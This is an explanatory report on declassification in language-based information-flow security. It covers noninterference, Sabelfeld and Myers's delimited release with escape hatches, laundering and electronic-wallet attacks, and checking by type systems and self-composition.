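# Delimited Release and Escape Hatches: Specifying What Information May Be Declassified

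## What does it mean to release part of a secret?

Declassification is the deliberate release of information derived from a secret. Most programs that handle secrets declassify something. A failed login reveals that the string entered is not the password. An employer publishes the average salary but keeps each salary private. A shop prints the last four digits of a card number on the receipt. In each case, the owner of the secret wants to release one fact and keep the rest secret. The difficulty is specifying this precisely enough that a program either satisfies or violates the specification.

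Delimited release and relaxed noninterference are two ways to specify which part of a secret a program may release. Sabelfeld and Myers proposed delimited release in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. The programmer names certain expressions over the program's variables, called escape hatches, and only the values of those expressions may become public. Peng Li and Steve Zdancewic proposed relaxed noninterference, in which the policy on a secret is a set of functions whose results may become public. Both weaken noninterference, an older and much stricter property.

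### Secret data and public data

Researchers who study information flow sort a program's data into security levels. Nearly everything in this report needs only two levels, high for secret data and low for public data. A low observer sees only the public data and outputs. Larger schemes arrange many levels in a lattice, an ordering in which information may move up but not down.

Access control, the usual protection for files, determines who may read data but not what happens to it afterwards. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, gives the example of a tax program that a user downloads and runs at home. The program needs the user's financial records, but it also sends billing information back to the vendor. That information could have the user's income encoded in it, and the user may have no way to tell. Sabelfeld and Sands (1999), in *A Per Model of Secure Information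 Flow in Sequential Programs*, give a similar example of an investment program that emails a log of its own usage to the developers. Access control cannot prevent these leaks because both programs are allowed to read the secret data.

Write `h` for a high variable and `l` for a low one. The plainest leak is a direct flow:

`l := h`

A compiler can catch that by forbidding assignments from high to low. Flows through branching are less obvious:

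`if h mod 2 = 0 then l := 0 else l := 1`

This program assigns only constants to `l`, yet `l` ends up holding the last binary digit of `h`. A program can leak this information even if one branch is empty. In a variant from the survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), `l` starts at 0 and the program sets it to 1 only if `h` is odd. When `h` is even, the branch doesn't assign to `l`, but an observer who sees that `l` is 0 still learns that `h` is even. A monitor that checked only this run for forbidden assignments would find none to stop.

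Cohen (1977), in *Information Transmission in Computational Systems*, noted that this case had intrigued earlier researchers, who had coined the terms "negative inference" and "implicit flow" for it. Cohen addressed it by comparing runs rather than asking what flows during a single run.

### Noninterference

In Cohen's term, a variable `b` strongly depends on a variable `a` if two runs of a program, started from states that differ only in the value of `a`, can end with different values of `b`. If no such pair of states exists, no information passes from `a` to `b`. In the lecture slides *Language-Based Security*, Chong describes strong dependency as essentially the key definition of noninterference in use today. The name "noninterference" goes back to a 1982 paper by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer.

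For a program with high and low variables the definition reads as follows. A program *c* satisfies noninterference if, for any two initial memories M₁ and M₂ that agree on every low variable, the final memories also agree on every low variable, provided both runs finish. In symbols:

M₁ =_L M₂ ⟹ c(M₁) =_L c(M₂)

Here =_L means "equal on all low variables" and c(M) is the memory that *c* leaves behind when it starts from M.

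One bad pair is enough to fail a program. For `l := h`, take `l` = 0 in both memories, with `h` = 2 in one and `h` = 3 in the other. The memories agree on `l` at the start and disagree at the end. The reverse assignment, `h := l`, passes. So does this, which looks alarming halfway through:

`(if h = 1 then l := 1 else l := 0); l := 0`

The last step overwrites whatever `l` held, so its final value is 0 regardless of `h`. Noninterference is an extensional property, meaning that it depends on a program's results and not on how it is written.

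What a program releases also depends on what counts as a result. The loop `while h ≠ 0 do skip` satisfies the definition above because the definition compares only pairs of runs that finish. Yet anyone who can see the program hang learns that `h` is not zero. Chong gives a stricter version, in which either both runs finish or neither does. Running time is harder to deal with. Smith describes a program whose two branches nominally do the same amount of work. On a server with a 16K data cache, it took twice as long when the secret was 0, because two arrays kept pushing each other out of the cache. Delimited release in its original form does not account for leaks through termination or timing either.

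### Where noninterference is too strict

Suppose the owner of `h` is happy for the world to know whether `h` is odd or even, and for it to know nothing else. The program is one line:

`l := parity(h)`

where parity is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. Run it with `h` = 2 and then with `h` = 3, and `l` comes out as 0 and then 1. The program fails noninterference, and it fails in exactly the way that `l := h` does. The property has no middle grade: a program that publishes one harmless bit and a program that publishes everything are both simply insecure. Password checkers and salary averages go the same way, as does any program that sells information and hands it over on payment.

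Designers of programming languages with security levels got round this by adding a command that lowers the level. In the language of Sabelfeld and Myers the parity program becomes

`l := declassify(parity(h), low)`

When the program runs, `declassify(e, low)` has the same value as `e`. It changes only the level that the compiler's checker assigns to the result, so the checker allows an assignment that it would otherwise have blocked.

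As a way of getting programs to compile this is fine. As a guarantee it is close to empty. The checker would accept `declassify(h, low)` just as readily, and then the whole secret is out. Nor is it enough for a reviewer to read each `declassify` and see that it contains only a parity. Let `h` be a number from 0 to 7, which takes three binary digits, and let `l0`, `l1` and `l2` be low:

`l0 := declassify(parity(h), low); h := h div 2;`
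`l1 := declassify(parity(h), low); h := h div 2;`
`l2 := declassify(parity(h), low)`

(`div` is division that drops the remainder.) If `h` starts at 6, the program releases the parities of 6, 3 and 1, which are 0, 1 and 1, and the observer computes 0 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 6. The program declassifies only parities but reveals all of `h`. This is a laundering attack, which uses a permitted release to reveal more than the policy intended, here by changing `h` between releases. The bare command lacks any reference to the secret's initial value.

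### Indistinguishability classes

A release can be described by what it leaves hidden. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, a survey of the definitions then in circulation, model an attacker's knowledge as a division of the secret's possible values into groups, such that the attacker cannot tell two values in the same group apart. These groups are the indistinguishability classes. For `h` from 0 to 7 they look like this:

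| What the observer learns | Classes | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7} | one class of eight |
| Parity of `h` | {0, 2, 4, 6} {1, 3, 5, 7} | two classes of four |
| Whether `h` ≥ 4 | {0, 1, 2, 3} {4, 5, 6, 7} | two classes of four |
| Parity, and whether `h` ≥ 4 | {0, 2} {1, 3} {4, 6} {5, 7} | four classes of two |
| Whether `h` = 5 | {5} {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7} | one of one, one of seven |
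| `h` itself | {0} {1} {2} {3} {4} {5} {6} {7} | eight classes of one |

An observer who sees the released value learns which class `h` is in, but not which member of that class it is. Two releases together divide each class of one by the classes of the other, so releasing both parity and "at least 4" leaves classes of two values each. Relabelling the released values doesn't change the classes, so publishing 7 − `h` leaves the same eight classes as publishing `h`.

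Counting the classes gives a rough measure of how much has leaked. Two classes leak at most one bit, four at most two, and eight at most three. However, the count doesn't show which information leaked. Parity and "at least 4" both have two classes, but an owner who minds people knowing the rough size of `h` will not think them equivalent. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore treat "how much" as an abstraction of "what". The row for `h` = 5, which works like a password guess, also has only two classes, but it reveals `h` completely for one value in eight and very little about it for the other seven.

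The classes can be used to test whether a program releases only what is permitted. A program releases no more than the parity of `h` if, for the same low inputs, any two values of `h` with the same parity produce the same low outputs. The one-line parity program passes. So does `l := 0`, since releasing less than the parity is allowed. `l := h mod 4` fails, because 0 and 2 are both even but produce different outputs, 0 and 2. The laundering program also fails, because 4 and 6 are both even but `l1` ends as 0 when `h` starts as 4 and as 1 when `h` starts as 6. It fails even though every value passing through `declassify` was a parity, because the test depends only on how the low outputs vary with the starting value of `h`.

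At one end of the table, all eight values share a class, so the test compares every value with every other, which is ordinary noninterference. At the other end, each value has its own class, so the test compares it only with itself and any deterministic program passes.

### Cohen's selective dependency

The idea dates from the 1970s. Sabelfeld and Myers describe Cohen's selective dependency as dividing the secret's possible values into subdomains and requiring noninterference as long as the secret stays within one of them. They call it a precursor of delimited release and illustrate it with odd and even numbers. Sabelfeld and Sands regard the equivalence-class model as selective dependency in different notation.

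The reasoning behind it already appears in the 1977 paper, which borrows from information theory the principle that a source can transmit information only if it can vary. For example, `b := a div 20` in general passes information from `a` to `b`. Restricting `a` to initial values between 0 and 19 stops this flow without changing the program, because `b` is then always 0.

Cohen then uses the principle to prove that a program is safe. The program runs `m := m + k × a` and then publishes `b := m mod k`, the remainder of `m` on division by `k`. Nothing about `a` leaks to `b`, because adding a multiple of `k` to `m` doesn't change the remainder. A method that simply chained flows together would still report a leak, because information flows from `a` into `m` and from `m` into `b`. Cohen's proof groups the states by the remainder of `m` and checks each group separately. With `k` = 2, for example,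 one group has even values of `m` and the other has odd values. Within each group, `m` can vary but `b` is always the same.

Cohen also warns that this method can miss a leak if the states are split by the value of the secret itself. In `if a then b := 0 else b := 1`, `b` is always 0 when `a` is true and always 1 when `a` is false. Nothing passes from `a` to `b` within either group, yet `b` reveals `a` completely. Cohen therefore rules out such splits for proofs that no information leaks at all. Selective dependency uses them to permit a partial release. For example, dividing the secret's values into odd and even, and forbidding leaks only within each group, allows a program to reveal whether the secret is odd or even.

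The 1970s version required someone to specify the subdomains as mathematical sets, and Sabelfeld and Myers knew of no automatic way to enforce any variant of the idea. An escape hatch is an easier way to specify the same sets. The programmer writes an expression such as `parity(h)`, and two values of `h` belong to the same set when the expression gives the same result for both.

### What, who, where and when

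By the mid-2000s there were a great many definitions of safe declassification, and it was often unclear how they related. Sabelfeld and Sands sorted them along four dimensions:

- *What*: which information about the secret may come out, such as its parity or its last four digits.
- *Who*: which people or parts of a system control the release, and whether an attacker can take that control over.
- *Where*: through which security levels, or at which points in the code, information may pass from high to low.
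- *When*: at what time or after what event the release may happen, for example only once a payment has arrived.

Delimited release and relaxed noninterference mainly address the "what" question, and a sound answer to one of the four questions can still leave a vulnerability in another. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop whose policy lets it reveal at most four digits of a card number per purchase, for its logs. The policy does not specify who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them can request a different four each time and learn all sixteen after four purchases.

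## How does delimited release define a permitted leak?

Noninterference requires any two runs with equal public inputs to produce equal public outputs. Sabelfeld and Myers's delimited release requires this only when every permitted expression also has the same initial value in both runs.

The permitted expressions come from the program's own text. Suppose a command *c* contains exactly *n* declassifications, `declassify(e₁, ℓ₁)` up to `declassify(eₙ, ℓₙ)`. Each eᵢ is an escape hatch, and ℓᵢ is the level to which the programmer releases it. The command satisfies delimited release if, for every security level ℓ and all initial memories M₁ and M₂:

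(M₁ =_ℓ M₂ and M₁(eᵢ) = M₂(eᵢ) for every i with ℓᵢ ⊑ ℓ) ⟹ c(M₁) =_ℓ c(M₂)

Here M(e) is the value of `e` in memory M, and ℓᵢ ⊑ ℓ means an observer at level ℓ may see data at level ℓᵢ. M₁ =_ℓ M₂ means the two memories agree on every variable an observer at level ℓ can see. As with noninterference, the conclusion applies only if both runs finish.

Under delimited release, if two starting memories look the same to an observer and every hatch open to that observer has the same value in both, the two final memories must also look the same to that observer. If any of those hatches has different values in the two starting memories, the definition does not require the final memories to look the same, because the owner has agreed to reveal that difference.

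The condition ℓᵢ ⊑ ℓ determines which hatches apply to an observer at level ℓ. Suppose a hospital has three levels, public below staff below secret, and a program contains `declassify(diagnosis, staff)`. The hatch applies to a staff observer, so staff data may vary with the diagnosis. It doesn't apply to a public observer, so the program violates delimited release if any public output varies with the diagnosis. With only two levels, high and low, the case ℓ = high is trivial. A high observer sees the whole memory, so M₁ and M₂ are identical and a deterministic program behaves the same on both. All the hatches below release to low, and `declassify(e)` is short for `declassify(e, low)`.

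Schoepe, Murray and Sabelfeld (2020), in *VERONICA*, a logic for proving concurrent programs secure, read the definition as an assumption about the attacker: the attacker may already know the value of every hatch. The program must then give away nothing further. They also have an example on which this reading is useful. An owner is willing to release the day and the month of a birth but not the year, and the program is

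`if birthYear > 2000 then l := declassify(birthDay) else l := declassify(birthMonth)`

The program declassifies only values the owner agreed to release, but it still leaks information about the year. An attacker who already knows that the birthday is 5 September and sees a 5 rather than a 9 learns that the year is after 2000. Delimited release rejects the program because two memories with that day and month, and with the years 1990 and 2005, agree on both hatches but end with different values of `l`.

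Sabelfeld and Myers state two propositions that tie the definition to noninterference:

- If a program satisfies noninterference, it satisfies delimited release.
- If a program contains no `declassify` and satisfies delimited release, it satisfies noninterference.

Noninterference requires equal outputs from every pair of low-equal memories, while delimited release requires them from only some of those pairs, so any program that satisfies noninterference also satisfies delimited release. If there are no hatches, the clause about hatches excludes no pairs, and the two definitions are equivalent.

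If the programmer writes `declassify(h)` for every secret `h`, any deterministic program satisfies delimited release. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the list of escape hatches, and someone still has to read that list and decide whether it is acceptable.

### Hatches refer to starting values

In the formula, M₁ and M₂ are the memories before the program runs. So `declassify(h)` permits the release of the initial value of `h`, not the value `h` holds when execution reaches that line.

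Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Tight Enforcement of Information-Release Policies for Dynamic Languages*, illustrate the difference with a credit card. The secret `h` is the expiry date, which the owner will release, and `h'` is the card number:

`h := h'; l := declassify(h)`

Two cards with the same expiry date but different numbers give the hatch the same value, yet `l` ends up with a different number for each card, so the program fails. A program may sometimes alter a variable before releasing it. Another of the paper's examples swaps two secrets and then releases their average, and it passes because the swap leaves the average as it was at the start.

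Sometimes a program fails because its hatch describes the wrong fact, even though the owner has no objection to what comes out. This one is adapted from Sabelfeld and Myers:

`h := parity(h); if declassify(h = 1) then l := 1 else l := 0`

Anyone reading the hatch would think that the program reveals whether `h` is 1. What it reveals is whether `h` is odd. Starting values of 2 and 3 expose the mismatch, since neither is 1 and yet `l` ends as 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The repair is to write down what the program really releases:

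`if declassify(parity(h) = 1) then l := 1 else l := 0`

The public outputs are the same as before for every input, and now the program passes. Sabelfeld and Myers regard this as a strength of the definition, since it makes the programmer be explicit. An inaccurate hatch does no harm if it errs on the generous side. `h := parity(h); l := declassify(h)` also passes, because its hatch permits the whole of the original `h` and the program gives out only one bit of it. (The type system that Sabelfeld and Myers supply for checking programs is stricter than the definition and turns this one down.)

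Graeme Smith concludes in *Declassification predicates for controlled information release* that if each hatch were evaluated at the moment of release, which is how most programmers would read the line, the definition would control where information comes out but no longer what comes out. The laundering programs would pass, since each releases the current value of its hatch.

Evaluating hatches on starting values causes a problem, however, when secrets arrive during the run. Lux and Mantel, in *Declassification with Explicit Reference Points*, describe a program that reads a hundred secret numbers from an input channel and then publishes their average. Delimited release rejects this program, though it does nothing improper, because the hatch refers to the values that the hundred variables held before the first read, and the program overwrites those. The original language has no input command,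 so this result depends on how one adds it. Lux and Mantel treat a read as an assignment of an unpredictable value, and they propose letting the policy name the point in the program at which to evaluate a hatch. Schoepe and colleagues avoid the problem by putting all the secrets in the input streams, making the streams part of the initial state, and writing each hatch as a function of the list of inputs.

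### The electronic wallet

Sabelfeld and Myers use the example of an electronic wallet to show an attack in full. The secret `h` is the amount of money in the wallet. The public variables are `k`, the price of an item, and `l`, the amount spent so far.

`if declassify(h ≥ k) then (h := h − k; l := l + k) else skip`

If the customer can afford the item, the program moves the price from the wallet to the running total. Otherwise it does nothing. The shop learns whether the balance covers the price, and the wallet's owner accepts this disclosure.

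Noninterference rejects the purchase because the secret balance affects `l`. With a price of 3 and nothing spent yet, `l` ends at 0 if the balance is 2 and at 3 if it is 5. Delimited release accepts the purchase because runs from any two memories with the same `k`, the same `l` and the same answer to `h ≥ k` end with equal public variables. If the answer is yes, both runs add the same price to the same total. If it is no, neither run changes anything. The balances may differ afterwards, but the observer doesn't see them.

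Now put the purchase inside a loop that sets the price. The public variable `n` starts as the number of binary digits in `h`:

```
l := 0;
while n > 0 do
    k := 2^(n−1);
    if declassify(h ≥ k) then (h := h − k; l := l + k) else skip;
    n := n − 1
```

(The loop in the original makes one more pass, at `n` = 0, which extracts nothing more.) With three binary digits and a balance of 5, the run goes like this:

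| Pass | Price `k` | `h` before | Is `h ≥ k`? | `h` after | `l` after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | yes | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | no | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | yes | 0 | 5 |

The answers yes, no, yes are the binary digits 101, or 5, and the running total is now a copy of the balance. A balance of 32 binary digits takes 32 passes, although it could have more than four billion values. The attack also empties the wallet. Sabelfeld and Myers mention this in a footnote but set it aside because it concerns the data's integrity, not its secrecy.

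Although the only `declassify` in this program contains the same comparison as the honest purchase, delimited release rejects the program. Suppose two memories both start with `k` = 8, `l` = 0 and `n` = 3, but `h` is 5 in one and 6 in the other. The public variables agree, and the hatch is false in both memories because neither 5 nor 6 is at least 8. Delimited release therefore requires the final values of `l` to be equal, but they are 5 and 6.

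The program overwrites the starting price of 8 on the first pass and never uses it, but the value still matters to the policy. The hatch `h ≥ k` permits a comparison with the price that `k` held at the start. When that price is 8, every three-digit balance gives the same answer, so the owner has permitted no information to be released. With a starting price of 6, the policy would let the observer tell 5 from 6, so this pair would no longer count against the program. The pair 4 and 5 would, because both are below 6.

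Changing the price once is already too much. Consider

`k := 4; l := declassify(h ≥ k)`

which leaves every secret untouched. Start with `k` = 8 and balances of 3 and 5. The hatch is false in both memories, and `l` ends as false in one and true in the other. A programmer who wants to compare the balance with 4 has to write `declassify(h ≥ 4)`, and then the program passes.

Honest shoppers run into the same rule. Graeme Smith takes a loop that buys an item at a fixed price `k` again and again while the money lasts, up to some maximum number of times. Compare a balance of twice the price with a balance of four times the price. Both cover the first purchase, so the hatch agrees. If the loop makes three passes, the first customer buys two items and the second buys three, and the totals differ. Smith considers a wallet that allows two purchases a reasonable thing to want. Two purchases reveal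 more than the hatch permits, though: the second one shows whether the balance was at least twice the price. A programmer who is content with that can declare it:

`if declassify(h ≥ 2*k) then (h := h − 2*k; l := l + 2*k)`
`else if declassify(h ≥ k) then (h := h − k; l := l + k) else skip`

For any positive price, this program has the same effect as two passes of the loop, and it satisfies delimited release. The results of the two comparisons, both on the starting balance, determine which branch the program takes.

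### A set of hatches is a partition

Hatches group whole memories into indistinguishability classes, just as the first section grouped the possible values of a single secret. Two memories are in the same class if every low variable and every hatch has the same value in both. A program satisfies delimited release if memories in the same class always lead to the same low output. The observer may then learn only which class the starting memory belongs to. *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security* (Mantel and Reinhard, 2007) describes the intended meaning of a hatch in the same way.

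For the wallet, the classes depend on the starting price. With a balance from 0 to 7 and the other public variables fixed, they are:

| Starting price `k` | Classes of `h` |
|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7} |
| 4 | {0, 1, 2, 3} {4, 5, 6, 7} |
| 6 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} {6, 7} |
| 8 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7} |

Each row has at most two classes. When `n` starts at 3, the attack produces eight different outputs in every row, so it must split at least one class whatever the price.

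One can state the same requirement for a single run, as Askarov and Sabelfeld do for a closely related definition. They use two sets of starting memories. The first set contains those that agree with the actual starting memory on the low variables and the hatches. The second set contains those that could have produced what the attacker has seen, so it shrinks as the attacker learns. The run is acceptable if every memory in the first set is still in the second. With a balance of 5 and a starting price of 8, the first set includes all eight possible balances. After the attack, the second set includes only the balance 5, so the attacker has ruled out seven balances that the policy did not allow the attacker to rule out.

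Adding a hatch divides the existing classes further and never merges any. Smaller classes mean fewer pairs of memories to compare, so a program that passed before still passes afterwards. Sabelfeld and Sands call this monotonicity of release and list it among four principles they recommend as sanity checks on any definition of declassification. The partitions of a set, ordered by how finely they divide it, form what *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022) and earlier work call the lattice of information. The hatches fix a point in this lattice, and the program must not rise above it.

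The partition can also show what hatches release jointly, which is easy to miss when reading them separately. Suppose the hatches are `h1 + h2` and `h1`. Two memories in the same class have the same sum and the same first number, so they also have the same second number. The program `l := h2` is therefore secure, even though nobody wrote `declassify(h2)`. Adding `h2` as a third hatch would change nothing, because it wouldn't divide any class.

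Since every hatch in the list applies at once, the list always means "all of these". Some owners want "one of these". Sabelfeld and Myers give the program

`if l then l := declassify(h1) else l := declassify(h2)`

which releases one secret or the other and never both. It passes, but the policy read off from its text permits both, so a different program with the same two hatches could publish `h1` and `h2` together. No single partition expresses "either but not both" and leaves the choice open. *Disjunctive Policies for Database-Backed Programs* (2023) therefore works with a set of partitions instead of one. *Renaming or Tightness* (2026) explains what that permits: whatever the observer deduces on a given run has to fit one of the alternatives, and which one it fits may vary from run to run.

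### Conditional release

A hatch may mix secret and public variables, as `h ≥ k` does. Sabelfeld and Myers count this as an advance on Cohen's original selective dependency, which divided up the values of the secrets alone and so couldn't make a release depend on public data. Sabelfeld and Sands show how far one can take it with a very small hatch:

`declassify(h * l)`

The observer knows `l`, so whenever `l` is not zero, they can divide the product by `l` to find `h`. For example, if `l` is 3 and the product is 12, then `h` is 4. If `l` is 0, the product is 0 for every `h` and the observer learns nothing. The hatch therefore expresses the policy "release `h` only if `l` is not zero at the start". In terms of classes, leaving the other variables aside, all memories with `l` = 0 are in one class whatever their values of `h`, and for any other `l` each value of `h` has its own class.

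With this hatch in the policy, a program may do

`if l ≠ 0 then l := h else skip`

and pass. The plain assignment `l := h` fails under the same hatch. Start with `l` = 0 and let `h` be 2 in one memory and 3 in the other: the products are both 0, and the outputs are 2 and 3. Nor can a program satisfy the condition on its own behalf. If it first sets `l` to 1 and then releases `h * l`, the same two memories convict it, because the hatch looks back to the time when `l` was still 0.

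The multiplication is a compact way to write a condition, but a programmer can also spell the condition out. Sabelfeld and Sands give the hatch

`if (payment > threshold) then topsecret else secret`

where `payment` is public and `threshold` is a constant. A customer who has paid enough gets the more sensitive item, and anyone else gets the less sensitive one. A hatch of this shape also covers the case of `h1` and `h2` above if the owner is satisfied that the public value of `l` should decide. The single hatch `if l then h1 else h2` releases exactly one of them for any starting value of `l`. For the shop, "has paid" means that the payment was already in memory when the program started. A payment that arrives halfway through the run leaves the starting value of `payment` as it was, and so it opens nothing.

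### Two programs that pass

Some programs satisfy delimited release although most readers would expect it to reject them. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss one in which `f` is any one-to-one function, meaning that it never gives the same result for two different inputs:

`l := declassify(f(h)); l := h`

If the programmer declares that `f(h)` may be released, and `f` is one-to-one, then a program that assigns `h` itself to the public variable `l` is secure under delimited release, even with no `declassify` around `h`. If the escape hatch `f(h)` has the same value in two memories, then `h` also has the same value in both, because `f` is one-to-one. The final values of `l` are therefore equal.

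The program is accepted only if `f` is one-to-one. If `f` gives the same result for two different values of `h`, those values agree on the hatch but `l` ends up different. For example, if `f` is parity, the values 2 and 4 are enough to reject the program.

When `f` is one-to-one, a declaration that `f(h)` may be released also permits the program to release `h` itself. This is unobjectionable for `f(h)` = `h` + 1 but more troubling for encryption. Encryption under a fixed key is one-to-one, because otherwise the recipient couldn't decrypt. An owner might reasonably declare that the encrypted secret may go out over a public network, and the definition then permits the program to send the secret unencrypted. Both versions partition the secret's possible values in the same way, with every value in a class of its own. Delimited release considers only which values an observer could tell apart in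 principle, not how much work it would take to recover `h` from `f(h)`. Sabelfeld and Sands note that such inversion lies outside the model. Password hashes raise the same difficulty in a slightly more complicated form, since two passwords can share a hash.

The other program is one that Sabelfeld and Sands themselves call rather extreme:

`if true then l := h*h else l := declassify(h*h)`

The condition is always true, so the second branch never runs. The first branch assigns a high value to a low variable without any declassification. The program still satisfies delimited release, because its text contains one hatch, `h*h`, and any two memories that agree on `h*h` end with the same `l`. The observer learns the absolute value of `h` but not its sign, as the hatch permits. If the first branch were `l := h`, the program would violate delimited release, because 3 and −3 have the same square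 but would give `l` different values.

A `declassify` can therefore permit a release even if it never executes. If a compiler deleted the unreachable branch, it would also delete the policy, leaving `l := h*h` with no escape hatches. That program behaves exactly as the original did, but it violates noninterference and therefore delimited release. Delimited release thus fails Sabelfeld and Sands's principle of non-occlusion, that a declassification must not mask other leaks, though it satisfies their other three principles.

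The result is less strange if one thinks of the hatches as a list scattered through the code. Sabelfeld and Myers say one could require programmers to declare all the hatches in a separate interface, and that they left this out because it makes no difference to the technical development. If `h*h` were declared at the top of the file, few people would be surprised that the program may publish it.

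A separate list would not help an owner who cares when the release happens. In `l := h; c; l := declassify(h)`, where `c` leaves `h` alone, the secret is in a public variable before the program gets to the line that is supposed to release it. Delimited release accepts this, and Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Localized Delimited Release*, observe that it is dangerous where early release matters, as in the sale of information. They regard a further example as worse in some respects:

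`h2 := 0; if h1 then l := declassify(h1) else l := declassify(h2)`

Here a nonzero number counts as true. If `h1` is not zero, the program declassifies it. If `h1` is zero, the program declassifies `h2`, which is also zero by then. In every run, `l` ends up equal to `h1`, including the runs that never declassify `h1`. Delimited release accepts the program because it treats both hatches as open from the start. Askarov and Sabelfeld reject it with a stricter definition, in which a hatch is open only after the run has reached it.

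## How is a program checked against its escape hatches?

Delimited release is a claim about every pair of starting memories that agree on the public variables and the values of the escape hatches. For a single three-bit secret, a tester could run the program on all eight values and compare the results. But two 32-bit secrets have about eighteen billion billion combinations, and if the language has loops, no algorithm can classify every program correctly. A practical checker therefore has to reject some secure programs, give no answer for some programs, or check each run as it happens.

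### The type system

Sabelfeld and Myers check programs with a type system, a set of rules that a compiler applies to the program's text without running it. The rules give each expression a level. A constant is low, a variable has the level its programmer declared, and a compound expression has the highest level among its parts. The exception is `declassify(e, low)`, which is low whatever `e` contains.

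For commands, the rules keep track of three things:

- the program-counter level, written pc, which is the level of the information that decides whether the command runs;
- U, the set of variables the command may update;
- D, the set of variables that appear inside a `declassify` in the command.

An assignment `v := e` passes only if the level of `v` is at least as high as both the level of `e` and pc. This blocks `l := h`. It also blocks `l := 1` inside a branch on `h`, because pc is high there. The program from the last section that released either the day or the month of a birthday fails for the same reason, since both of its assignments to `l` are inside a branch on the birth year.

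So far this is an ordinary type system for noninterference, and it would not catch laundering attacks. The sets U and D stop these attacks by preventing a program from updating a variable and afterwards declassifying an expression that contains it. In a sequence `c1; c2`, no variable may be in both the U of `c1` and the D of `c2`. A loop body can run more than once, so no variable in its U may be in the D of the body or of the loop condition. An `if` needs no such rule, because the program evaluates the condition before it enters a branch and then runs only that branch.

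For the wallet attack, which wraps the purchase in a loop that keeps changing the price, the sets come out like this:

| Part of the program | U | D |
|---|---|---|
| `k := 2^(n−1)` | {k} | empty |
| The purchase | {h, l} | {h, k} |
| `n := n − 1` | {n} | empty |
| The whole loop body | {h, k, l, n} | {h, k} |

The purchase passes on its own because, although `h` is in both sets, the program compares the balance with the price before it takes the money out. The loop fails because `h` and `k` are in both sets and the body may repeat. The body also fails without the loop, since it sets `k` immediately before the purchase. Fixing the price would remove only `k` from the overlap, so a legitimate loop that buys the same item several times fails too. The version with two explicit comparisons, `h ≥ 2*k` and `h ≥ k`, passes because it updates `h` only after the last comparison it makes.

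### Why the rule is enough

Sabelfeld and Myers prove that every program the type system accepts satisfies delimited release. If nothing in a hatch changes before the program reaches it, the hatch has the same value there as at the start. One can then treat that value as an extra public input, and the rest is the usual noninterference argument.

The proof uses induction to derive the theorem for a whole program from the assumption that it holds for the program's parts. Most cases are routine, but the sequence `c1; c2` is the hard one.

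Suppose two starting memories M₁ and M₂ agree on the low variables and on every hatch in the program. By the assumption about `c1`, running `c1` from each gives memories N₁ and N₂ that agree on the low variables. Using the same assumption about `c2` also requires N₁ and N₂ to agree on the hatches in `c2`, but we only know that M₁ and M₂ agree on them.

By the rule about U and D, `c1` updates no variable that appears in a hatch of `c2`, so each of those hatches has the same value in N₁ as in M₁, and the same value in N₂ as in M₂. The hatches therefore still agree between N₁ and N₂, and the theorem for `c2` implies that the low variables are equal at the end.

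The program that launders a secret through repeated parities shows what goes wrong otherwise. If `h` starts as 4 in one memory and 6 in another, `parity(h)` is the same in both. After `h := h div 2`, the values are 2 and 3, which have different parities. The next declassification then reveals a difference between the two memories that the hatch `parity(h)` did not reveal at the start.

Loops reduce to this case. If the loop condition is low, it has the same value in both runs on every pass, so both runs repeat the body the same number of times, and the loop is equivalent to a long sequence. If the condition is high, the pc rule forbids low assignments in the body. The proof considers only pairs of runs that finish, so `while h ≠ 0 do skip` passes the type system even though its termination reveals whether `h` is 0.

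### What the type system turns away

The standard example of its cost is

`h := parity(h); l := declassify(h)`

which satisfies delimited release, as the last section explained. The type system sees an update of `h` followed by a hatch containing `h`, and rejects it. It would reject `h := h; l := declassify(h)` as well. The rule asks whether a program assigns to a variable, not whether the assignment makes any difference.

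Usually the repair is easy: move the calculation into the hatch and write `l := declassify(parity(h))`. Sometimes the strictness is even welcome. The last section ended with programs that satisfy delimited release and probably shouldn't, such as

`l := declassify(f(h)); l := h`

where `f` is one-to-one. The type system rejects that one at `l := h`, a plain flow from high to low. It also rejects the program whose only `declassify` sits in an unreachable branch, and the one that publishes `h` before it reaches the line that declassifies it. A programmer who relies on the type system therefore gets somewhat more than the theorem promises.

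### Running two copies of the program

Another approach, called self-composition, checks the definition itself. Delimited release concerns pairs of runs, whereas ordinary verification tools look for a single run that goes wrong. To bridge the two, one joins two copies of the program, with separate variables, into one longer program. For the parity example it reads:

```
assume lA = lB and hA = hB;
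hA := parity(hA);  lA := hA;
hB := parity(hB);  lB := hB;
assert lA = lB
```

The `assume` line restricts the tool to runs in which the public variables agree and the hatches, here just `h`, agree on the starting values. The tool then has to prove the `assert` line. That is easy in this case, so self-composition accepts the program that the type system rejected.

For the wallet attack, the assumption is that `kA = kB`, `lA = lB`, `nA = nB`, and `hA ≥ kA` has the same truth value as `hB ≥ kB`. The assertion is false, and a tool that searches for counterexamples can return two memories as evidence, such as a starting price of 8 in both with balances of 5 and 6, whereas a type error only identifies a line of the program.

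Self-composition also matches the definition's more surprising results. It accepts `l := declassify(f(h)); l := h` if the tool can establish that `f` is one-to-one. And if either copy runs forever, the program never reaches the `assert`, so self-composition misses leaks through termination, as the type system does.

Terauchi and Aiken tried the method in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Problem* (2005) and extended it to permitted functions of a secret in the style of Li and Zdancewic. The automatic tools of the time could not verify many realistic programs in this form, and Terauchi and Aiken doubted that better tools would change that.

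The difficulty arises even in a loop over purely public data. Suppose a program computes the `n`-th Fibonacci number from a public `n` and puts it in `l`. Both copies get the same number, but they run one after the other, so the first loop is over before the second starts. To prove `lA = lB`, the tool needs a description of what the first loop computed that is exact enough to match against the second. In effect, it has to infer that the loop computes Fibonacci numbers, whereas a type checker only has to check that no secret goes in.

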